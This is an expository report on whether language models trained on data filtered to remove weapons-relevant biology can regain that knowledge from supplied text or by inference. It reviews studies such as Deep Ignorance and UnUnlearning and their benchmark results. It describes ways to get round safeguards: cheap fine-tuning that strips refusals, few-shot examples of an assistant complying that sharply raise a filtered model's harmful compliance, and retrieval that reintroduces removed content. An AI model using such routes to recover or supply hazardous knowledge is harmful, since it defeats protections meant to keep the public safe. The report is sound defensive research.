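# How language models can recover knowledge filtered from their training data, through supplied text and through inference

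## What data filtering removes and how removed knowledge can return

Data filtering removes text on a chosen subject from a language model's training data. The goal is a model that has no knowledge of the subject, whereas most other safety measures train the model to withhold what it knows. Developers use filtering mainly to remove text that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. But the model can still gain the missing knowledge if someone gives it the removed text after training, or if it infers the content from text that the filter left in.

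### Weights and context

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the developer runs the program over an enormous corpus and keeps adjusting the weights to improve the predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, and at weeks or months of work for tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model acquires facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them by hand. If thousands of pages call Paris the capital of France, predicting "Paris" in the right place improves the model's predictions, so training tends to adjust the weights to do so. Saying that the model "knows" the capital of France need mean only that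 its weights have been adjusted in this way.

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset so that it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The context, which is the text the model is given when it answers, changes from one use to the next. It includes the question, the conversation so far and any document the user has pasted in. An answer can draw on either the weights or the context. The model can name the capital of France from its weights, but if a user pastes in the minutes of yesterday's meeting and asks who missed it, the answer can only come from the context.

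Researchers test the two separately. In a closed-book test, the model gets only the question; in an open-book test, the prompt also includes a passage containing the answer. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by the open research group EleutherAI introducing its study of the same name, compares the open-book test to a search tool with perfect retrieval, because the prompt always includes the right passage and no misleading text. Many products routinely use retrieval, which is software that fetches documents from the web or a database and places them in the model's context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with web access and other components. Filtering changes the model but not the web pages the system can retrieve.

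### What a filter does to a corpus

A pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so filtering has to be automated. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a filter built to remove biology text that bears on weapons risk. The researchers used a language model to extract a blocklist of about 6,000 technical terms from a collection of relevant papers, then searched every document in the corpus for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90 per cent of the total, stayed in the corpus without further checks. Depending on the version, the filter either removed all the remaining documents or used a small classifier, trained to tell worrying papers from ordinary biology, to make the final decision on some of them. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for pretraining.

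In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) scored every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more harmful text but also more ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects where they found that an over-aggressive filter did most of its damage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens (words or pieces of words) from within documents. They report that this reduces the unwanted ability just as much as document filtering does, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering also has uses besides weapons safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out near-duplicate text, sexual content and personal data.

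Researchers call the subject to be filtered out the forget domain, and everything the model should still know the retain domain. Filtering is difficult at the border between them, where permitted text carries information about the forbidden subject. This adjacent data is plentiful in biology. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious uses of its models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to develop a weapon is also used to develop an antidote or a vaccine. A developer that wants a model to be useful in medicine therefore has to leave much of this data in.

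### Why delete, when a model can refuse

The usual safeguard is to fine-tune a model until it declines dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports the argument that such training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor the traffic and block dangerous exchanges that get past this training. It can't do this with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and users can remove the safeguard with further training. Steph Guerra, whose team tested several such models, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

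Unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a subject from a finished model, has not held up much better. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, undid the protections developers had added after pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) starts from the same observation that unlearning is quickly reversed, while filtering holds up longer.

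EleutherAI argues for filtering on the grounds that a model ignorant of a subject is unlikely to help with it, even when fully jailbroken (when a user has got round all its refusals). The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained withstood far more hostile fine-tuning than earlier safeguards had. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute still counted stringent filtering among the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, though it found the protection less than durable in the models it tested. The case for filtering assumes that the model is ignorant of the subject, but removing text from its training data does not guarantee this.

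### Two routes back

Ostermill is an invented town whose first settlers arrived in 1819. A developer wants a model that cannot give the founding date, and deletes every page that states it: the encyclopedia entry, the local history society's website and the tourist leaflets. The developer keeps the other pages about Ostermill because the model should still help people with the town's trains and restaurants. After training, the model guesses the date wrong in a closed-book test, so the filter has worked.

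If a user then pastes in a chapter of the town's history and asks again, the model answers 1819, even though its weights have not changed. Finding an answer in a passage is a general skill that the model learned from the rest of its training, so filtering out text about Ostermill's founding does not remove it. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same effect when they put the relevant text in their filtered models' prompts.

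The effect is the same whether the user or a search tool supplies the chapter, and developers do combine filtering with search tools. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data of these open-weight models, then later trained them to use a browsing tool that fetches information from beyond their training data. This is understandable, since people want models that can look things up, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives it as the reason that measures taken during training can provide only limited guarantees.

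The second route is inference, which requires no supplied text. The filter left in a summer fair programme that announces Ostermill's 200th anniversary in 2019. The programme never mentions 1819 or the settlers, so a filter that looks for statements of the founding date would not remove it. A model that learned about the fair from its training data can work out the founding year by subtracting 200 from 2019.

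The model can do the subtraction in more than one way, and experiments have to distinguish them. It may write out its steps before it answers (a chain of thought), first recalling the anniversary and then subtracting 200 from 2019. Or it may give the date without writing any steps. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, calls this out-of-context reasoning: the model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, none of which appears in the context. The reasoning may happen while the model computes its answer, or in some sense it may have already happened during training.

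Weaker clues make that last possibility easier to picture. Suppose there was no fair, but the corpus contains a surveyor's map of 1818 showing only marsh on the site, a record of a baptism in the new chapel in early 1820, and a few dozen similar scraps. No page gives the date, and hardly any date except 1819 fits them all. If training pushes the weights towards whatever makes the whole collection easier to predict, it could push them towards 1819, and the model might then state the year without any clues in its prompt. Experiments are needed to show whether training does this, and how reliably.

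Writers on filtering disagree about how seriously to take this route. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment techniques, holds that a model cannot generate information absent from pretraining unless someone adds it later, through further training or through the context. The Ostermill fair programme is a counterexample if "absent" means that no page states the date. If it means that no page or combination of pages implies the date, the claim is close to true by definition, but few filters achieve that. Glarou and Jaggi are more cautious. They write that any filtering rule is an estimate of which documents teach the subject, so a model can keep learning about it from the retained text even under sophisticated selection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice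 from harmless data that a filter has approved.

The town example also makes inference look too easy. A model can work out a founding date from an anniversary with one subtraction, but most of the biology and chemistry that developers filter out presumably takes many more steps to infer from what they leave in.

### Missed documents and fine-tuning

If the filtered model answers 1819 in a closed-book test, it may simply be recalling the date from a document that the filter missed. For example, a blog might give the date in Roman numerals, or a travel guide might give it in Portuguese. Evaluators need to rule out this explanation before they credit the model with inferring the date.

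Real filters miss some harmful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) names good labels at scale as the critical difficulty of the method, since every document has to be judged harmful or harmless. Chen and colleagues' best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on a test set of documents that they had generated with a language model. But when they used it as a second step in filtering a real corpus, the trained model did slightly better on weapons-related questions than a model trained without any filtering. They suspect that real pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately set their filter wide, removing a lot of harmless text to catch more of the harmful text.

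The remedy depends on whether the filter missed documents or the model inferred the knowledge. A more accurate filter would catch missed documents, but it wouldn't prevent inference. To do that, the developer would have to filter more broadly, removing the fair programme, then the surveyor's map, and eventually most of what anyone has written about Ostermill. One can check the corpus for stray pages in a made-up example, but nobody can be sure of finding them all among hundreds of millions of real documents, so any claim that a filtered model has inferred something is open to doubt.

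Someone can also fine-tune the finished model on the deleted history. This puts the date back into the weights, and the model will give it in a closed-book test like any other fact. Fine-tuning can be cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) restored what filtering had removed from models trained on protein sequences, at a computing cost of about 80 dollars for the largest. Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to make a filtered model with a billion weights as good as an unfiltered one at predicting such text. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues still trailed unfiltered ones on exam questions after 300 million tokens. These studies used different models and different measures, so their figures don't settle how durable filtering is.

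This report does not cover how well filtering holds up under fine-tuning. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on the deleted text already has that text, and the result doesn't show what the model could do with the data the filter left in. Fine-tuning will still come up as a laboratory method, because researchers who study inference often use it to plant clues in a model. In those experiments, it matters whether the planted text contains only the clues or also the answer.

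If a developer truthfully says that it did not train its model on X, what can anyone conclude about what the model can do with X?

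## The theoretical argument that deleting text does not delete what follows from the rest

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that nobody can conclude much. Their short paper, from Google DeepMind, is a theoretical argument without experiments. It is mainly about unlearning, but they extend the argument to knowledge that a model never learned, so it also applies to filtering.

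### The ununlearning argument

The argument defines knowledge broadly as any information available to the model, whether in its weights, its prompt or documents it can retrieve. By this definition, a developer who removes information from the weights has dealt with only one of the places where the model can find it.

Shumailov and colleagues then separate two purposes of unlearning, privacy and what they call content regulation, and their argument is about the second. In privacy cases, a person asks a company to remove their records from a model, and the company can list those records. In content regulation, a developer wants the model to be unable to do something, such as help develop a weapon, but has no list of the texts that the ability comes from.

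The standard for successful unlearning comes from privacy research. As *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) recounts, Cao and Yang counted a removal as successful if the resulting model has the same distribution as one retrained from scratch without the removed data. Training involves chance, so the definition compares the range of models that each process could produce. A method that meets this standard exactly is called exact unlearning. Shumailov and colleagues treat exact unlearning as the limit of what any removal method can achieve. If a model that never saw the data can still do the forbidden thing, every unlearned model presumably can too. A filtered model is already at this limit for the documents that the filter caught, because it never trained on them.

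*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) gives some formal support by proving that an unlearning method whose guarantee holds for every training algorithm can do no better than retraining. But this limit applies only to removing a given set of texts, so a developer can go beyond it by deleting more texts or training the model to refuse.

Shumailov and colleagues next divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest units of given fact, and theorems, which follow from the axioms. Their toy example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose the developer forbids tigers and erases the concept perfectly. All six axioms stay, because the first three are needed for cats and the other three for zebras. A user can then write in the prompt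 that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

They call this ununlearning. It works through in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from a description in the prompt. They write the result as

M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

where M is the original model, M′ is the model after unlearning and X is the forbidden material. With a suitable prompt in front of it, M′ gives about the same outputs on X as M does. The relation doesn't require M′ ever to have known X, so M′ can just as well be a model that someone pretrained on filtered data. Their definition of ununlearning explicitly includes knowledge that was "never learned".

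The relation also puts no limit on the length of the prompt, so the prompt may contain every deleted document. In that case the relation is close to trivial for any model that reads well, and the user must already have the documents. The tiger case is more worrying because the user supplies only one sentence and the weights supply the rest. How much a user has to supply depends on how much the filter left behind. It can range from the whole chapter that gives Ostermill's founding date to nothing at all, if the model can work the date out from the fair programme. The tiger prompt lies between these extremes.

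### Stated and implied information

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), a group of more than thirty researchers in machine learning, law and policy, reach a similar conclusion in different terms in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They distinguish observed information, which appears explicitly in the training data, from latent information, which does not appear there but can be derived or elicited from the trained model. If one sentence in the data says that Carlos will be at a party in Susan's home on Thursday, and another says that she lives in Philadelphia, then Carlos's presence in Philadelphia that day is latent information, though they note that he could attend by video call. They also define higher-order concepts, such as Spiderman, gravity or mathematical reasoning, as complex combinations of observed and latent information, and acknowledge that the dividing line is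 somewhat arbitrary.

A developer can search a training set for observed information and delete it, but latent information has no document of its own to find. Researchers often call retraining without the unwanted data the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues keep the quotation marks because retraining directly removes only observed information, and its effect on latent information is hard to predict.

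Whether the training data states something or only implies it depends on what the filter counts as a statement. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes filters that delete any training sequence sharing a run of n tokens with a listed text. A smaller n catches more partial copies but also deletes more unrelated text. The paper reports that removing the listed texts does not always stop a model from completing them word for word.

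Bogen and colleagues' most concrete illustration is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the data include personal photographs in which he appears. Because those photographs show Mickey Mouse directly, the case is closer to a filter missing a document than to a model inferring what was removed.

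Another of their examples is Susan's phone number. If a developer deletes every mention of it, the model may still produce it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. But being able to print any phone number isn't enough to identify Susan's. If the corpus says that she lives in Philadelphia, the model might get the area code right, but it would have to guess the other digits.

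### What the remaining text has to contain

The difference between the area code and the other digits can be put in terms of information. Call the deleted fact z and the remaining corpus R. The filter has removed every sentence that states z. A reader of R can learn something about z only if R would have been more probable under some values of z than under others:

P(R | z = a) ≠ P(R | z = b)

for at least one pair of possible values a and b. Otherwise R leaves the reader exactly where they started, however clever they are.

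Suppose a corpus contains many sentences saying that a certain coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, along with a log of 100 flips, 70 of them heads. A filter deletes the sentences and leaves the log. The probability of getting that exact log is 0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰ if the chance of heads is 0.7, and 0.5¹⁰⁰ if the coin is fair. The first probability is about 3,700 times the second, so the log still favours 0.7 over 0.5, even though no remaining sentence mentions a bias.

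The log is less useful for choosing between similar values. It favours 0.7 over 0.6 by only about 9 to 1, and it barely separates 0.7 from 0.69. The reader recovers "roughly 70 per cent", which may or may not be precise enough for their purpose. A shorter log is also weaker evidence. If the developer had left only ten flips, seven of them heads, the odds against a fair coin would be about 2.3 to 1. So the more clues the developer deletes, the less a reader can infer, and the developer has to decide how much to delete.

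Now suppose instead that the deleted fact is a six-digit door code that a machine chose at random. If the filter catches every copy, and no remaining text depends on the code, each of the million possibilities is as likely as before. A better model trained on the same corpus would do no better. (People who choose their own codes tend to use birthdays, and then the rest of the corpus might help.)

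Several recent papers turn this condition into a measure. *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026), which is about systems that keep a long-term memory of documents, defines deletion leakage as the mutual information between the deleted material and whatever state remains. Mutual information is the average amount you learn about one thing from knowing another, and it is zero only when the two are independent, as with the random code. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (2026) takes a similar approach to a deleted database cell, proposing a guarantee that limits how much an observer's belief about the cell can change. An observer who had good reason to suspect the answer before looking may still suspect it afterwards.

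*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines a weaker guarantee that is closer to what a filter does. An observer should learn nothing from the model's outputs about the deleted set beyond what the retained data and prior knowledge already reveal. A model could meet this definition and still give Ostermill's founding date, if it got the date from the fair programme.

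Knowledge that follows from general principles is like the coin. If a developer deleted every statement of Pythagoras' theorem, the rest of geometry would still imply it. Measured results are often closer to the door code. The number of patients who recovered in a particular trial depended on events that other documents may not record, although similar trials narrow the range. Practical know-how, such as the adjustments that get an unreliable instrument to work, may appear only in the deleted text or may never have been written down. Bogen and colleagues give a related example from drug discovery. A model can propose formulas for new drugs, but it cannot by itself determine whether they are safe for people, which is why laboratory experiments and clinical trials exist.

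The strength of the case against filtering therefore depends on how much dangerous knowledge is of each kind. Neither Shumailov and colleagues nor Bogen and colleagues estimate this.

### Derivable by whom, and at what cost

A corpus can imply a fact that nobody can extract from it. For example, the product of two very large prime numbers determines both of them, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them with ordinary computers, and widely used forms of encryption rely on this. The primes are safe only because the computation is too hard, unlike the door code, which is safe because the information is gone.

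A language model faces more ordinary obstacles. It must have learned the premises, some of which may appear in only a few documents, then combine them and pick the right conclusion out of many wrong ones. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to foresee what a model can infer from harmless knowledge. They give this as a reason not to rely on unlearning, which seems right, but it also means nobody can assume the inference will succeed. The difficulty also depends on the model, so a filter that is adequate for one model may not be enough for a stronger one trained on the same corpus.

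Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, writing that models may rebuild removed abilities by recombining the harmless knowledge they keep. They present this as a basic limit on unlearning as a way to control what a model can do, and consider the method better suited to removing specific records. The claim is plausible, but evidence for it is easy to misread. For example, Bogen and colleagues cite researchers who unlearned biohazard information from a model, then restored the ability by training it on unrelated, benign text. If the text really was unrelated, it is more likely that unlearning had hidden the knowledge without removing it. That would be a problem for unlearning, but it would not be evidence about whether a model can infer what it never saw.

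A user can also do some of the reasoning. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that has forgotten that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child but still knows that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. A user can ask for these two facts and infer that Wyatt is Camila's child, though the inference would fail if he were her stepchild. Wu and colleagues therefore define deep unlearning as requiring that the target fact not follow, by any of a given set of rules, from the facts the model retains. This standard is strict because it counts a fact as recoverable even if the model would never make the connection. It suits a simple family tree better than a subject where combining the facts takes expertise.

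Reading a definition is also not always enough to be able to use it. In the toy example, a tiger is just a big, striped cat, so the definition is complete. Real tigers have a diet, a range and a way of hunting, and a model that had only the definition would know none of these. M′ will match M on questions that can be answered by combining the prompt with the remaining knowledge, but may do much worse on the rest. Shumailov and colleagues note in their definition of in-context learning that descriptions alone are not enough for some tasks. Open-book tests of filtered models measure how much this matters in practice.

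### The cost of deleting the premises

The developer could delete the axioms too, but the model would then lose abilities the developer wants it to have. If the model has no concept of "big" or "striped", a user can't define a tiger for it in one sentence, but the model can't reason about zebras either. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about chemistry. A school curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and they think removing all of it to prevent this would probably be overbroad.

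The developer does not have to delete every premise, however. Deleting either the year of the fair or the number of the anniversary would block the inference about Ostermill. Wu and colleagues define a minimal deep unlearning set as a set of facts whose removal blocks every derivation of the target. Every fact in the set is necessary, because restoring any of them would make the target derivable again. Their test world had 100 fictitious people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules of inference. Blocking a single fact could require removing more than ten others, and for over half of the facts their algorithm found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats the choice of what to delete as a minimum-cut problem. It maps the reasoning paths that lead to a fact and looks for the set of cuts with the lowest total weight that blocks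 them all.

When Wu and colleagues tried four unlearning methods on four models, none removed 80 per cent of a minimal set while keeping 80 per cent of the other facts, on average over 55 targets. At best, they kept 77 per cent of the other facts. Even removing 80 per cent of the set doesn't meet their definition, because one surviving path is enough for the deduction. But these methods edit a finished model, and much of the damage came from their imprecision. A filter could leave out the ten or so facts before training, a small share of the 700 in the test world. Filtering is harder outside the test world because no one has a list of all the facts in a pretraining corpus or of the rules that connect them, and the corpus may repeat each fact in thousands of documents.

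Other researchers accept that some information will leak and look for the best compromise. *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation* (2026) considers a deleted item that is correlated with its neighbours in the data. It seeks a way to redact as few neighbours as possible while keeping leakage below a chosen limit. *Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) calculates the exact trade-off in a simple case. It treats the forget domain, the retain domain and the edited dataset as three probability distributions, and measures how far apart they are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly the penalty for predicting data from one distribution with the probabilities of another. The edited data should be at least α away from the forget domain and at most ε away from the retain domain.

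If the three distributions are bell curves of the same shape, they differ only in where their centres lie, and in the simplest case one can picture them as points on a line. Let D be the divergence of the forget domain from the retain domain. Edited data that match the retain domain exactly are already D away from the forget domain, so that much removal is free. To get any further away, the edited data have to move past the retain domain and out the other side, which distorts what the developer wanted to keep. The smallest possible distortion is

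ε = (√α − √D)²

for any α of at least D. If D is 1, a removal of 4 costs a distortion of 1. If the domains are more alike, with D at 0.25, the same removal costs 2.25. This fits the trouble that filters have with biology, where the forbidden and permitted subjects lie close together.

Text doesn't follow a bell curve, so the numbers don't carry over to language models. But Allouah and colleagues also prove a more general bound. Any model that fits the edited data as well as possible will predict the forget domain worse than an ideal predictor would, by at least α minus an allowance for differences in the inputs alone. The bound concerns average performance, so a model could satisfy it and still infer one particular fact.

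Developers could delete less text if models learned most of a domain from a few documents. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) reports experiments in which Allouah and colleagues had to delete at least half of the relevant examples to halve a model's performance, although the paper starts from the observation that a small part of a domain often carries much of its influence. To halve an image classifier's accuracy on cats, they had to delete 80 per cent of the cat pictures at random, or 50 per cent if they chose the pictures well. To halve the detection rate for toxic comments, they had to delete 85 per cent of the toxic examples even when they chose well.

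For concepts with both harmful and harmless uses, *ConceptGuard* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, replaces the goal of deletion with that of a model that keeps the concept but does not apply it harmfully. This avoids damaging permitted uses, but it leaves in the weights the knowledge that filtering was meant to keep out.

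## Experiments that give a filtered model the missing text

If Shumailov and colleagues are right, a filtered model should be able to use deleted knowledge as soon as it appears in the prompt. Testing this properly is expensive, because researchers have to pretrain two models from scratch that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the *Deep Ignorance* study, released in August 2025 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They ran all their pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract.

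### The models and the filter

The researchers trained every model, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from an English web corpus of about 410 million documents. The other 50 billion made up a final phase called annealing. Half of that text came from new web pages, and most of the rest came from scientific papers, Wikipedia and worked examples of following instructions. The researchers included more science in this phase than the published recipe they modelled it on, because they wanted the unfiltered model to do reasonably well on questions about the forget domain. Otherwise, the model would lack the knowledge that filtering was meant to keep out, even without a filter.

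Filtering left less data, so the researchers repeated a little of the rest to give every model the same number of tokens. All other settings were identical. Any difference in scores therefore comes from the filter, apart from chance variation between training runs.

The filter has the two stages described earlier, a blocklist of technical terms and a classifier for the documents the blocklist flags. The classifier processes each flagged document in chunks and estimates how likely each chunk is to concern the forget domain. The researchers set the threshold very low, so a document failed the filter if any chunk scored above roughly 1 per cent.

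They compared two main versions. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document flagged by the blocklist, which came to 8.42 per cent of documents in pretraining (the first 500 billion tokens) and 9.36 per cent in the final phase. The weak filter does the same in pretraining, but in the final phase it removes a flagged document only if the classifier also rejects it, which came to 4.96 per cent of documents.

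On documents with known labels, the blocklist flagged 98 per cent of those on the forget domain. Harmless text made up between 42 and 56 per cent of everything it flagged, depending on the test set. That share would be higher in a real corpus, where documents on the forget domain are much rarer.

Web pages that explain the subject in everyday words could have passed through the filter, and the test behind the 98 per cent figure can't show how many did. Most of the forget-domain documents in the test were scientific papers, or versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The researchers took the rest from web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them.

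### What the models know without help

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, to measure how little a model knew. Subject experts wrote its roughly 1,270 questions, each with four possible answers. The benchmark is called a proxy because its questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind. A model that knows little of this nearby material presumably knows little about weapons either.

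Random guessing scores 25 per cent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, presumably because the experts qualified true statements more carefully than false ones. The team also gave three larger language models the four answers without the question, and they scored between 50 and 55 per cent. A model could therefore score well above chance on this benchmark without knowing any biology. On the full set of questions, the longest-answer rule beats both of the main filtered models, which scored about 40 and 41 per cent.

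The researchers made two corrected versions. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. The second is a cloze test with 1,076 questions, which shows the model one answer option at a time. The researchers place each option after the question, measure the probability the model assigns to it, adjust for length, and count the most probable option as the model's choice. They left out questions that make no sense without the full list of options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

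EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered model, lists scores for the whole family of models. One of them was trained with an "extra weak" filter, which uses the classifier throughout but sets a much higher bar for removing text. The last column averages four benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Model | Pretraining documents removed | Final-phase documents removed | Multiple choice (868) | Cloze (1,076) | General average |
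| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | none | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Extra weak filter | 0.94% | 2.02% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Random guessing | | | 25% | 25% | |

On the cloze test, both the weak and strong filters reduced the model's score to chance level. Random guessing on 1,076 questions would usually score within about 2.6 percentage points of 25 per cent, and both scores fall inside that range. Neither filter did much harm to the model's general ability.

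The multiple-choice scores are harder to read. At 34 and 35 per cent, they are about half as far above chance as the unfiltered model's score, and much too far above it to be luck. The filtered models might know some of the answers, either from missed documents or from adjacent data. But shortcuts could also explain the difference, because the researchers removed a question only if all three larger models had guessed it. One can work out from their totals that those three models would still get between 27 and 34 per cent of the remaining 868 questions right without seeing them. That nearly covers the filtered models' scores. (Guessing well from the options may itself take some biology, so the two explanations overlap.)

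The extra weak filter removed less than 1 per cent of pretraining documents, yet it had more than half of the strong filter's effect on the cloze score. Most of the knowledge this test measures seems to come from a small part of the corpus, which helps a developer who can identify that part.

A low score could also mean that the filter had removed practice material for multiple-choice tests along with the biology. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, which they had screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the roughly 10-point gap between them stayed the same. The filtered model therefore probably scored lower because it lacked knowledge.

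Another of their experiments shows that a model can score higher on WMDP-Bio without gaining the knowledge that the benchmark is meant to measure. They had a language model rewrite the papers on the forget domain so that the biology was false, then added these papers to the final training phase. They expected the false papers to make the filtered models even worse at WMDP-Bio, but the scores often went up. The models can't have learned the right answers from false papers. The researchers suspect that text that sounds like biology made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

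The experiment's design probably makes the filter look better than a developer could expect in practice, because the researchers built the blocklist from the collection of papers used to write the benchmark's questions. They did not see which question came from which paper, but they knew in unusual detail which topics the benchmark covered. A developer worried about a real weapon would have no such collection unless experts assembled one, and making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over 200,000 dollars.

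The unfiltered model also didn't know much. It scored 43 per cent on the 868 questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta open-weight model of about the same size, scored 65 per cent after training on far more text. The researchers stopped training once their model got half of the original benchmark right, and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. A larger model that learns more from each document might also learn more from the documents that a filter misses.

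As mentioned earlier, the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one after heavy fine-tuning on the forget domain.

### The same questions with the abstract supplied

O'Brien and colleagues created new questions for the open-book test because they needed to know which passage contained each answer. They gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet the abstracts of 1,000 papers on the forget domain and had it write one question with four possible answers for each abstract. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

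In their instructions, the researchers also tried to prevent the shortcuts that had undermined WMDP-Bio. They told Claude to avoid making the right answer the longest, and they decided in advance which letter would be correct. The question had to make sense on its own, without mentioning the paper, so they could ask a model the same question with and without the abstract in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but only slightly below the unfiltered model when given it.

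The question and the four options were the same with and without the abstract. The filtered models did not do well on the closed-book version, so their improvement must have come from the abstract rather than from clues in the options. A model that had trained on almost nothing about the subject could use a passage about it nearly as well as a model trained on the unfiltered corpus, so Shumailov and colleagues' prediction holds for questions of this kind.

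The researchers suggest that the small remaining gap exists because the best answers draw on both the prompt and the weights. If the chapter on Ostermill says only that the settlers arrived in the year of the Peterloo massacre, only a model that has learned some English history can answer 1819, even with the right page in the prompt. Scientific abstracts rely on this kind of background all the time, since they rarely explain their terms. The small size of the gap is therefore a little surprising, and the most likely explanation is that few of the questions depended on anything outside the abstract.

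People who already have the abstract could read it themselves. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about search tools. They also see a legitimate use for the result, since a company could give the missing documents only to trusted users.

### Examples without the answer

Supplied text can also be related to a question without answering it. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 other WMDP-Bio questions, with their correct answers, before each test question. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered model given the same examples. That makes sense if the filtered models lack particular facts, because the solved questions show what an answer looks like, and perhaps the subject of the test question, but seldom contain its answer.

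Examples were much more effective when the filter had targeted a kind of behaviour. The researchers also tested two models with 1.7 billion weights that another group had trained, one on ordinary data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They scored how far each model complied with harmful requests, from 0 (no compliance) to 1. When the prompt contained only the request, the filtered model scored 0 and the unfiltered one 0.16. When the prompt included examples of an assistant complying, the filtered model scored 0.85 and the unfiltered one 0.67.

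Their proposed explanation is that filtering can keep out precise knowledge, such as a scientific fact that appears in a small number of documents, but not a general tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything, because a few examples are enough to convey a tendency. One pair of small models is weak evidence for this, but it fits the open-book result, where the filtered models recovered once the prompt contained the particular fact they needed. If it's right, the amount of text someone has to supply depends on how specific what's missing is. Any good set of examples will do for a tendency, while each missing fact needs its own source.

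### Circuit breaking

Filtering couldn't stop a model from using the abstract, so O'Brien and colleagues tried adding a second safeguard called circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Researchers train a small set of added weights until text on that subject no longer produces internal activity resembling the original, while keeping the activity on permitted text the same.

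Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them do badly on the open-book test, even with the abstract in the prompt. Filtering only affects which facts end up in the weights, whereas circuit breaking interferes with how the model processes text, so it matters much less whether the text came from a user, a search tool or the model's training.

Circuit breaking was about as effective as filtering on the closed-book tests. EleutherAI reports that the unfiltered model with circuit breaking scored 29 per cent on both corrected versions of WMDP-Bio. Adding circuit breaking to the weakly filtered model lowered its multiple-choice score from 34 per cent to 25 per cent, the level expected from random guessing.

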